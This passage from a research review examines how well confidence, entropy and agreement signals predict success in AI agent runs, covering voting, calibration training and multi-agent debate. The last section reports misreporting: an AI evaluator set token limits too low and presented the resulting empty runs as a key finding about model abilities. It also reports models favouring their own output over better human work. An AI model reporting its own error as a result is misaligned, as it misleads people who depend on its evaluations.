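Zhang and colleagues also tested ways for the agent to use its confidence ratings. When the agent kept its earlier ratings and the reasons for them in its working memory, the AUROC of the lowest step on ALFWorld rose from 0.667 to 0.807. In the full method, the agent also reconsidered any action whose confidence was below a threshold, and its success rate rose from 63.6 to 74.3 per cent. But reconsidering often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started with confidence near the maximum. In some failed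 runs, though, the agent found a plausible justification for a wrong plan, and its confidence rose from about 0.5 to 0.9. A search that ranked runs after this step could favour errors that the agent had originally rated with lower confidence.

The best summary also depends on the task. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in 15 environments. On average, the last step worked best for searching documents and for interactive tasks such as customer service. The mean over all steps worked best for programming, where an agent revises its solution repeatedly.

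### Which signals carry over to tool use

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, by Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), is the most direct comparison of signal families. They tested four open-weight models and GPT-4o mini on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a test of tool calling, and on simulated customer service tasks for an airline (50), a telecoms company (114) and a retailer (114). They graded one run per task and sampled three more to measure agreement.

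Scores based on token probabilities transferred poorly between models and datasets. Of 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. In 21, the whole 95 per cent interval was below 0.5, compared with about six expected if every score were at chance. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the total probability of the agent's action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns but 0.23 when taken from the first turn. Ranking GPT-4o mini's runs by the turn with the lowest average token probability gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the retail tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. The telecoms figure is imprecise because the model completed only 12 of those tasks, but a developer who chose the rule using retail tasks would have had no indication that it might fail on telecoms tasks.

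Self-assessment did better. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the model its own transcript after the agent's last action and asked whether the run had succeeded. This measure, P(True), had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks.

Agreement between runs was often the strongest signal, especially when it was measured by comparing the sets of tools the agent had used or by having another model judge whether two runs had the same outcome. The model-judged version reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on the telecoms tasks. The success rate there was 11 per cent, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures, and matching failures produce a high confidence score.

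The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement between actions. These averages use the best score from each family for each model and dataset, which favors token probabilities because that family had the most variants.

Agreement between complete runs can be measured only after the agent has finished several of them. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only the next action, which is closer to what a search could use during a run. With this method, the AUROC on airline tasks was at most 0.59 for GPT-4o mini.

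Oh and colleagues found similarly weak signals in stronger models. They averaged token entropy, log-probability and stated confidence over entire retail and telecoms runs. For GPT-4.1, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. For Kimi-K2.5, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 on the retail tasks and from 0.58 to 0.66 on the telecoms tasks. However, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5 per cent of the telecoms tasks, which left few failures to detect.

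### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

One reason for weak step scores is that a decision can look certain only because an earlier, uncertain choice has already settled it. UProp, a 2025 method that Vazhentsev and colleagues used as a baseline, separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones, which it estimates by sampling alternative runs. A standard identity from information theory expresses the idea:

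$$H(A_t)=H(A_t\mid h_{t-1})+I(A_t;h_{t-1}).$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of action $A_t$ given the history. The second is the mutual information between the action and the history, which measures how much the action depends on what happened before.

In the flight-booking example, suppose that the model chooses the earlier Friday in five of eight runs and the later one in three. Several steps later, each run is about to book its chosen date with near certainty. The first term is then close to zero, but the second is

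$$-\left(\tfrac58\ln\tfrac58+\tfrac38\ln\tfrac38\right)=0.66.$$

If a search used only the current step's uncertainty, all eight runs would appear confident. The inherited uncertainty shows that the date is still in doubt, but like semantic entropy, it describes the whole set of runs, so it cannot rank them.

In Vazhentsev and colleagues' interactive tasks, UProp was the only uncertainty score that predicted failure better on average than the success rate of tool calls. But every uncertainty score, including UProp, did worse on average than the number of steps in a run. The comparison left out runs that had reached the step limit, so timeouts don't explain why the step count predicted failure. Task difficulty may explain it, since harder tasks could take more steps and also fail more often.

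### Confidence after a tool result

A tool result can make an agent's next tokens more predictable without making its answer more likely to be right. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked token entropy for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult expert questions. The agents ran in several harnesses, the programs that pass a model's requests to tools and return the results. Entropy often fell after tool feedback, both in runs that ended with a correct answer and in those that ended with a wrong one.

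Some of this fall may come from the agent repeating or reformatting text that a tool has just returned. If a flight-booking agent searches the wrong date, the tool still returns real flights and prices. The agent can be nearly certain which flight is cheapest, even though the results don't show whether the date is right. A pruning method that scored runs just after a tool call would tend to favour runs that had just received a result over those still waiting for one.

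*AlphaDiana* also plots average entropy against output length and shows long wrong runs with low average entropy, both with and without a harness. Low entropy therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, but the plots do not measure how well entropy ranks runs. Repetition can make text look confident and may explain some of these runs. A model checked wrong answers to expert questions for errors and, of those it checked, found repetitive cycles in 37 per cent from one harness and 39 per cent from another.

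The type of tool may also matter. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model's stated confidence without tools, with tools it was only prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The table gives average confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so each row compares the same questions.

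| Questions and tool | No tools | Tools through prompting | Tools after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to noise in retrieved documents and to the definite feedback that running code gives. The subject matter also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the tool. Even the lowest confidence figure, 0.868 on AIME 2024, is far too high for a model that answered 18 per cent of those questions correctly.

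Tool results can also expose a confidently wrong run if the scoring uses them. Vazhentsev and colleagues recorded facts about each tool call, such as whether a search had returned any new documents. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, combining these facts with stated confidence improved the ranking of failures from 0.32 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. An agent that keeps getting the same documents may report high confidence even though it probably lacks the evidence it needs. The facts did not help on another question set, where they did not include whether the documents were new.

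### Trained predictors and calibration training

A developer with graded runs can train a predictor to combine weak signals. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from a run's token log-probabilities and used logistic regression to predict success from them. The features included how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps. They tested this on eight sets of tasks with six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

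The predictor improved calibration much more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the trained predictor had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.686 for the log-probability of the last step, and an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.604. On graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.649 for the better of two log-probability scores. Such a predictor is therefore much more useful for estimating how many runs will fail than for choosing between runs. Some of the improvement in ranking may come from the number of steps, which can reflect a task's difficulty.

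Vazhentsev and colleagues found that trained predictors transferred well between some similar settings but were close to random when moved from household tasks to software engineering. Their own method needed about 10 to 15 graded runs from the new setting before it did better than an untrained score.

Xuan and colleagues instead trained the agent itself to state better confidence. An obvious reward for this is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence $q$. With that reward, a right answer stated with zero confidence earns $1-1=0$, the same as a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. Their alternative keeps the two apart:

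$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)&\text{if the answer is right}\\-\beta_2q^2&\text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive constants. A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Across three open-weight models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, training with calibration rewards reduced ECE by up to 68 per cent and raised AUROC by up to 17 per cent, both in relative terms. With this reward, accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained for correctness alone. The improvement in AUROC shows that the training did more than lower every rating, although these figures compare answers to different questions.

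### Forecasts of success as a run gets longer

At every step, Lin and colleagues' agents also forecast the probability that the whole task would succeed. They made the first forecast with their first action, so it was almost an advance forecast. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers indicate overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" means steps 1 to 10 and "late" means steps 41 to 50. The HotpotQA agents had up to six steps to answer questions by searching for articles.

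| Model and task | Runs | Mean steps | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 3.2 | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 2.7 | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 33.5 | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 38.3 | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

In all four cases, overconfidence increased with the number of steps. The late-run figure for Gemini, the only closed model, comes from just 13 forecasts.

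The gap between forecast and success rate can rise without the agents becoming more confident, because runs that go well finish early and the late figures cover mostly runs in trouble. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was −0.166 at the first step, when all 300 runs were in progress and 65.7 per cent would succeed, so its average forecast was 49 per cent. At the sixth step, only 15 runs remained, 13.3 per cent of them succeeded, and the gap was +0.320, so the average forecast was 45 per cent. The forecast had fallen slightly while the success rate had dropped by more than 50 points, so the agent's mistake was not lowering its forecast enough when a search ran long.

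Llama's forecasts seem to have risen as well. Its early gap and overall success rate imply an early forecast of about 62 per cent. Its late gap implies an average late forecast of at least 83 per cent, since a success rate cannot be below zero. The runs that lasted may have had higher forecasts from the start, but by the end the model was very confident in runs that were almost certain to fail.

On ALFWorld, these forecasts ranked runs worse than the step number alone did. The step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, while the forecasts had 0.53 and 0.29. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, and Qwen2.5-32B's may have too.

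Task difficulty accounts for an unknown part of the step number's predictive success. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of ALFWorld task and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14 per cent of the time. A late step therefore often indicates a hard task. A search that compares sibling runs after the same number of steps cannot use the step number to rank them. The forecasts could still be useful there, even though they did worse than the step number across tasks.

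ALFWorld's repeated games could help answer that question. Each model played each game three or four times on average, so an analyst could compare forecasts from the same game at the same step. Lin and colleagues used the repeats to study how errors cluster but did not publish such a comparison. The other studies in this section that measured calibration in agent runs reported one result for each set of runs, without separating short runs from long ones.

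Pruning could save a lot of computation if it identified failing runs early. Among ALFWorld runs whose first wrong step came early, only 3 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's and 6 per cent of Llama's succeeded, so dropping these runs then would have lost few successes. But both models' stated confidence averaged about 0.85 at the first wrong step, so a rule that dropped runs with low stated confidence would probably have kept many of them.

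None of these experiments pruned any runs, so they cannot show how often pruning by uncertainty would drop the run that would have succeeded. Their calibration figures also may not hold for runs that survive pruning. The late ALFWorld forecasts cover every run still in progress, including those with low confidence earlier. Pruning would have removed those runs and left a more confident group, whose success rate could be higher or lower than that of the runs Lin and colleagues observed.

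## Choosing among actions and agents during a run

An agent can also use uncertainty during a run to choose its next action or decide how far to trust another agent. Lee and colleagues tested the first use with a web-browsing agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. At each step the agent reads the code of the current page and takes one of eight kinds of action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling.

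The two main sets of tasks were WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether each run succeeded. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Its runs average 17.4 steps, and a language model judges whether they succeeded.

### Voting on the next action

Their method, CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), goes through the same five stages at every step of a run:

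1. The model proposes several candidate actions for the current page.
2. A language model groups candidates that amount to the same thing, such as the answers "N/A" and "Not found".
3. The program counts the votes for each group and computes an uncertainty score. The score is either the vote entropy or 1 minus the margin between the two most common actions.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent executes the most common action.
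5. If the score is above the threshold, the arbiter, which is another call to the same model, reads the page and the list of candidates and picks one.

If nine of ten candidates agree, the entropy is 0.33 and 1 minus the margin is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent executes the majority action whichever score it uses. If the votes split five, three and two, the scores are 1.03 and 0.8, and the arbiter decides.

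The table compares success rates for CATTS and simpler methods. The DeepConf rows use the version that ranks candidates by their mean token confidence.

| Method | Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Majority vote | 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Majority vote | 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| Majority vote | 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepConf | 5 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
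| DeepConf | 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Arbiter at every step | 5 | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| CATTS, best threshold | 5 | 47.9% | 32.0% |

Voting helped on WebArena-Lite, although going from ten candidates to twenty doubled the compute without improving results. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent did worse with every increase in the number of votes. These figures come from a single run of the benchmark, but the decline is steady.

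Lee and colleagues think that equivalent actions with different wording split the vote. This happened on GoBrowse, a third, easier set of tasks, where success without grouping fell from 83.3 per cent with one candidate to 80.1 per cent with 32. The Online-Mind2Web agent grouped its candidates but was told to keep actions separate when in doubt, so some splitting may have remained.

The most common action may also have been wrong, in which case more votes make the error more likely, as on exam questions. If the model proposes the right action 40 per cent of the time at a decisive step and the same wrong action the rest of the time, a vote over five proposals is right 32 per cent of the time and a vote over twenty only 19 per cent.

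The arbiter's results fit both explanations. With five candidates at each step, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was 7.2 points higher than that of a vote over five. The model must therefore often have proposed a better action that lost the vote.

### Filtering candidate actions by token confidence

DeepConf is the closest of these methods to pruning by uncertainty. Here it filtered and weighted the candidate actions at each step instead of whole reasoning traces.

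On WebArena-Lite, DeepConf's best result was 0.6 points above the majority vote, or about one task. On Online-Mind2Web, its results ranged from 18.3 to 24.7 per cent, all below the arbiter's 27.4. But all three versions did slightly better than a majority vote over the same ten candidates, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The largest gain was on GoBrowse, where runs last only four to six steps. With twenty candidates, ranking by mean confidence reached 90.3 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for voting.

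On average, then, filtering by token confidence did not lead this agent to choose worse actions than voting did. But these are success rates for whole tasks. Lee and colleagues do not report what share of the surviving candidates were wrong, or how often a discarded one would have been right, so $t$ and $f$ remain unknown.

### Asking for a second judgement only when votes are split

CATTS did better than either voting or arbitration alone, but the table overstates its advantage because Lee and colleagues picked the best of a range of thresholds using the same tasks they report results on. Averaged over all thresholds, its success rate on WebArena-Lite was 45.6 per cent, 2.4 points above voting with ten candidates.

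Every result in this threshold sweep equals a whole number of the 165 tasks, which suggests that each comes from one run, not an average of three. A gain of 2.4 points is only four tasks, so a single setting is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because 51 of the 56 tested combinations of threshold, score and number of candidates beat voting with the same number of candidates.

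CATTS also raised success rates with other models. For Qwen3.5-122B, a vote over five candidates was no better than a single sample, at 34.5 per cent, while CATTS reached 40.6 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a closed model, the rate rose from 42.2 to 44.0 per cent.

Failed runs had higher vote entropy on average than successful ones, and the difference grew at later steps. This is evidence that vote entropy is informative about success, but the comparison pools different tasks, so it does not show how well entropy ranks runs of the same task.

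### When the agreed action is wrong

Using the arbiter at every step can do harm because it sometimes overrules a correct majority. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery store. Nine of the ten candidate actions were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose to click "Pantry Staples" instead, and the run failed.

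Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs. The success rate was 46.9 per cent among runs in which the arbiter never overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7, and 35.0 per cent among runs in which it did so at least once. Long runs give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority and may also fail more often, which could explain part of the difference. A comparison with voting is more informative. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks with low average entropy and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with higher entropy.

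This shows that a strong majority was a better guide than the arbiter, but not how often the majority was right. The arbiter runs on the same model as the agent and may make the same mistakes. It can also choose only among the actions already proposed. In the runs with ten candidates, all ten agreed at about 40 per cent of steps. If the agreed action is wrong at one of those steps, the arbiter has no alternative to choose, even if CATTS calls it.

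Suppose the flight-booking agent samples ten actions. Nine proceed to payment for the earlier Friday, and one asks the customer which date is right. Because the majority is strong, CATTS selects payment. A lower threshold would bring in the arbiter, but the arbiter would be given the same ambiguous request that led to the wrong date in nine of the ten samples.

The published results don't include how often agreed actions were wrong. An experimenter could find out by restoring the page at steps with strong agreement in failed runs and trying a different action to see whether the run then succeeds. Even the best version of CATTS failed on more than half of the WebArena-Lite tasks, so there would be many failed runs to examine.

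### What agreement between agents is worth

Developers can also have several agents work on the same task and compare their results. If all the agents run the same model, their agreement is much like agreement between repeated samples. Different roles or instructions change their prompts, but not what the model learned in training.

How much agreement adds depends on how often two agents are wrong on the same question, and on the chance $s$ that they then give the same wrong answer:

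$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{\Pr(\text{both right})}{\Pr(\text{both right})+s\,\Pr(\text{both wrong})}.$$

Suppose each agent is right on 60 per cent of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then $s=1/3$ and an answer they agree on is right 87 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the agents tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 55 per cent and both are wrong on 35 per cent. Let $s$ be 0.87, the average across models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. When the agents agree, their answer is right 64 per cent of the time, hardly better than one agent's answer. Using a different model as the second agent helps only if it fails on different questions or gives different wrong answers.

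### Ding's audit of agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured agreement within and between models on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course ran three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples per question and 265,000 in total. The table shows the GPQA results without an instruction to reason first. "Strong agreement" means that at least 80 per cent of the samples gave the same answer.

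| Model | Majority answer right | Strong agreement | Wrong despite strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the mid-sized model's. A rule that accepted the largest model's answers whenever agreement was strong would have been wrong almost half the time. In a separate comparison, asking the mid-sized model to reason step by step lowered its error rate under strong agreement from 39 to 28 per cent.

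Many of these errors were repeatable. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts. Some errors came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in content on only 56 per cent of them. Rearranging the input could therefore expose some confident errors that repeated sampling would miss.

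Agreement was more useful for deciding how much to sample. Stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60 per cent, with the same error rate. But sending low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36 per cent accuracy over both question sets, compared with 40 per cent for always using the mid-sized model.

Ding also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on some of the same GPQA questions, with only ten samples each. The table covers the 46 questions that GPT-4.1 also answered. The chance rate accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain option letters.

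| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, although the difference for Opus could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, but a few of the answers listed as correct may be wrong.

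Ding concludes that agreement across companies is not in itself evidence of correctness, but the counts suggest that it is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, depending on the Claude model. Their shared answer was wrong in roughly 21 to 45 per cent of those cases, whereas GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about half of all the GPQA questions it answered.

None of these questions involved tools or actions, and current frontier models are much stronger than GPT-4.1. The audit also compares different questions, so it does not measure how well agreement ranks attempts at the same task.

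### How similar the errors of different models are

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

That figure probably overstates how much bias they share. If three sound forecasters all give an unpredictable event a 50 per cent chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. But human forecasters face the same unpredictability, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them. This suggests the models do have more in common, although the human figures come from separate research.

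Models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, and gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of those. The two models had no publicly stated connection, so a developer would have to compare their answers on graded questions to find the overlap.

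Even when models make different errors, the system needs a way to tell which one is right. Voting works badly if most of the models share a mistake. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe instead reads the second model's internal state, which can reveal some errors that the first model repeats in every sample. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a reliability model in which the rule for combining answers can also fail. It concludes that adding agents makes a claim about reliability easier to defend but does not automatically make the system more reliable.

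### Confidence in debates between agents

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and arguments, and may then revise their own answers. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), recent work suggests that the gains from debate are unstable and often come more from combining the answers than from the exchange.

Confidence can affect both the final vote and the discussion. Lin and colleagues describe a system called ReConcile that uses it for both. If agent $i$ votes for answer $v_i$ with stated confidence $c_i$, each answer $y$ gets the score

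$$S(y)=\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} w(c_i),$$

and the answer with the highest score wins. The function $w$ adjusts for the different ways in which models use the confidence scale. The system also shows the reasoning of confident agents to those who disagree.

Suppose two agents give the right answer with weights of 0.4 each, and a third gives a wrong answer with a weight of 0.9. The wrong answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If the other two then read the third agent's argument and change their answers, all three end the debate agreeing on the wrong answer, and a later check based on agreement would not detect the error.

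Agents' instructions can make this more likely. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), debaters receive a prompt stating that confidence scores reflect an argument's reliability. The prompt includes an instruction to examine low-confidence answers further but none to do the same for high-confidence answers, so a confident error may get less scrutiny than a correct answer given with low confidence.

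Better calibration should reduce this danger, but *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that agents may ignore even well-calibrated scores or respond to them inappropriately. It trains agents both to state their confidence and to use other agents' confidence. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies similar training when one agent passes its answer to the next, and reports higher accuracy than when agents pass on answers without confidence scores. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of the answers passed on with a confidence of 0.9 would be wrong.

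Another option is to judge agents by their record. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) rates each agent's answer by how often that agent was right in similar past debates. An agent that sounds certain but has often been wrong in such cases would have less influence. This method requires a store of graded debates, and it cannot detect a mistake that the agents share if it has never come up before.

Blocking an agent's message altogether is closer to pruning. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) proposes blocking messages with low token-level confidence before other agents see them. No one appears to have measured what share of wrong messages would still get through, which would require grading the blocked messages as well as the delivered ones.

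### Models judging their own work

A model that selects among results may also favour its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

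A search could help an agent that stops at its first attempt by making it produce alternatives to compare. If the same model then chooses between its own result and someone else's, it may keep the worse one. The finding does not show how a model would rank several of its own runs, since a preference for its own work could raise its opinion of all of them equally. The finding also concerns the model's judgement of finished work, which may differ from its token or vote entropy.

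An earlier round of these tests included a mistake that agreement would not have exposed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating the pilot with the same limit would probably have produced similar failures and made the false finding look more certain. Rerunning the failed cases with a higher limit would have revealed the error.
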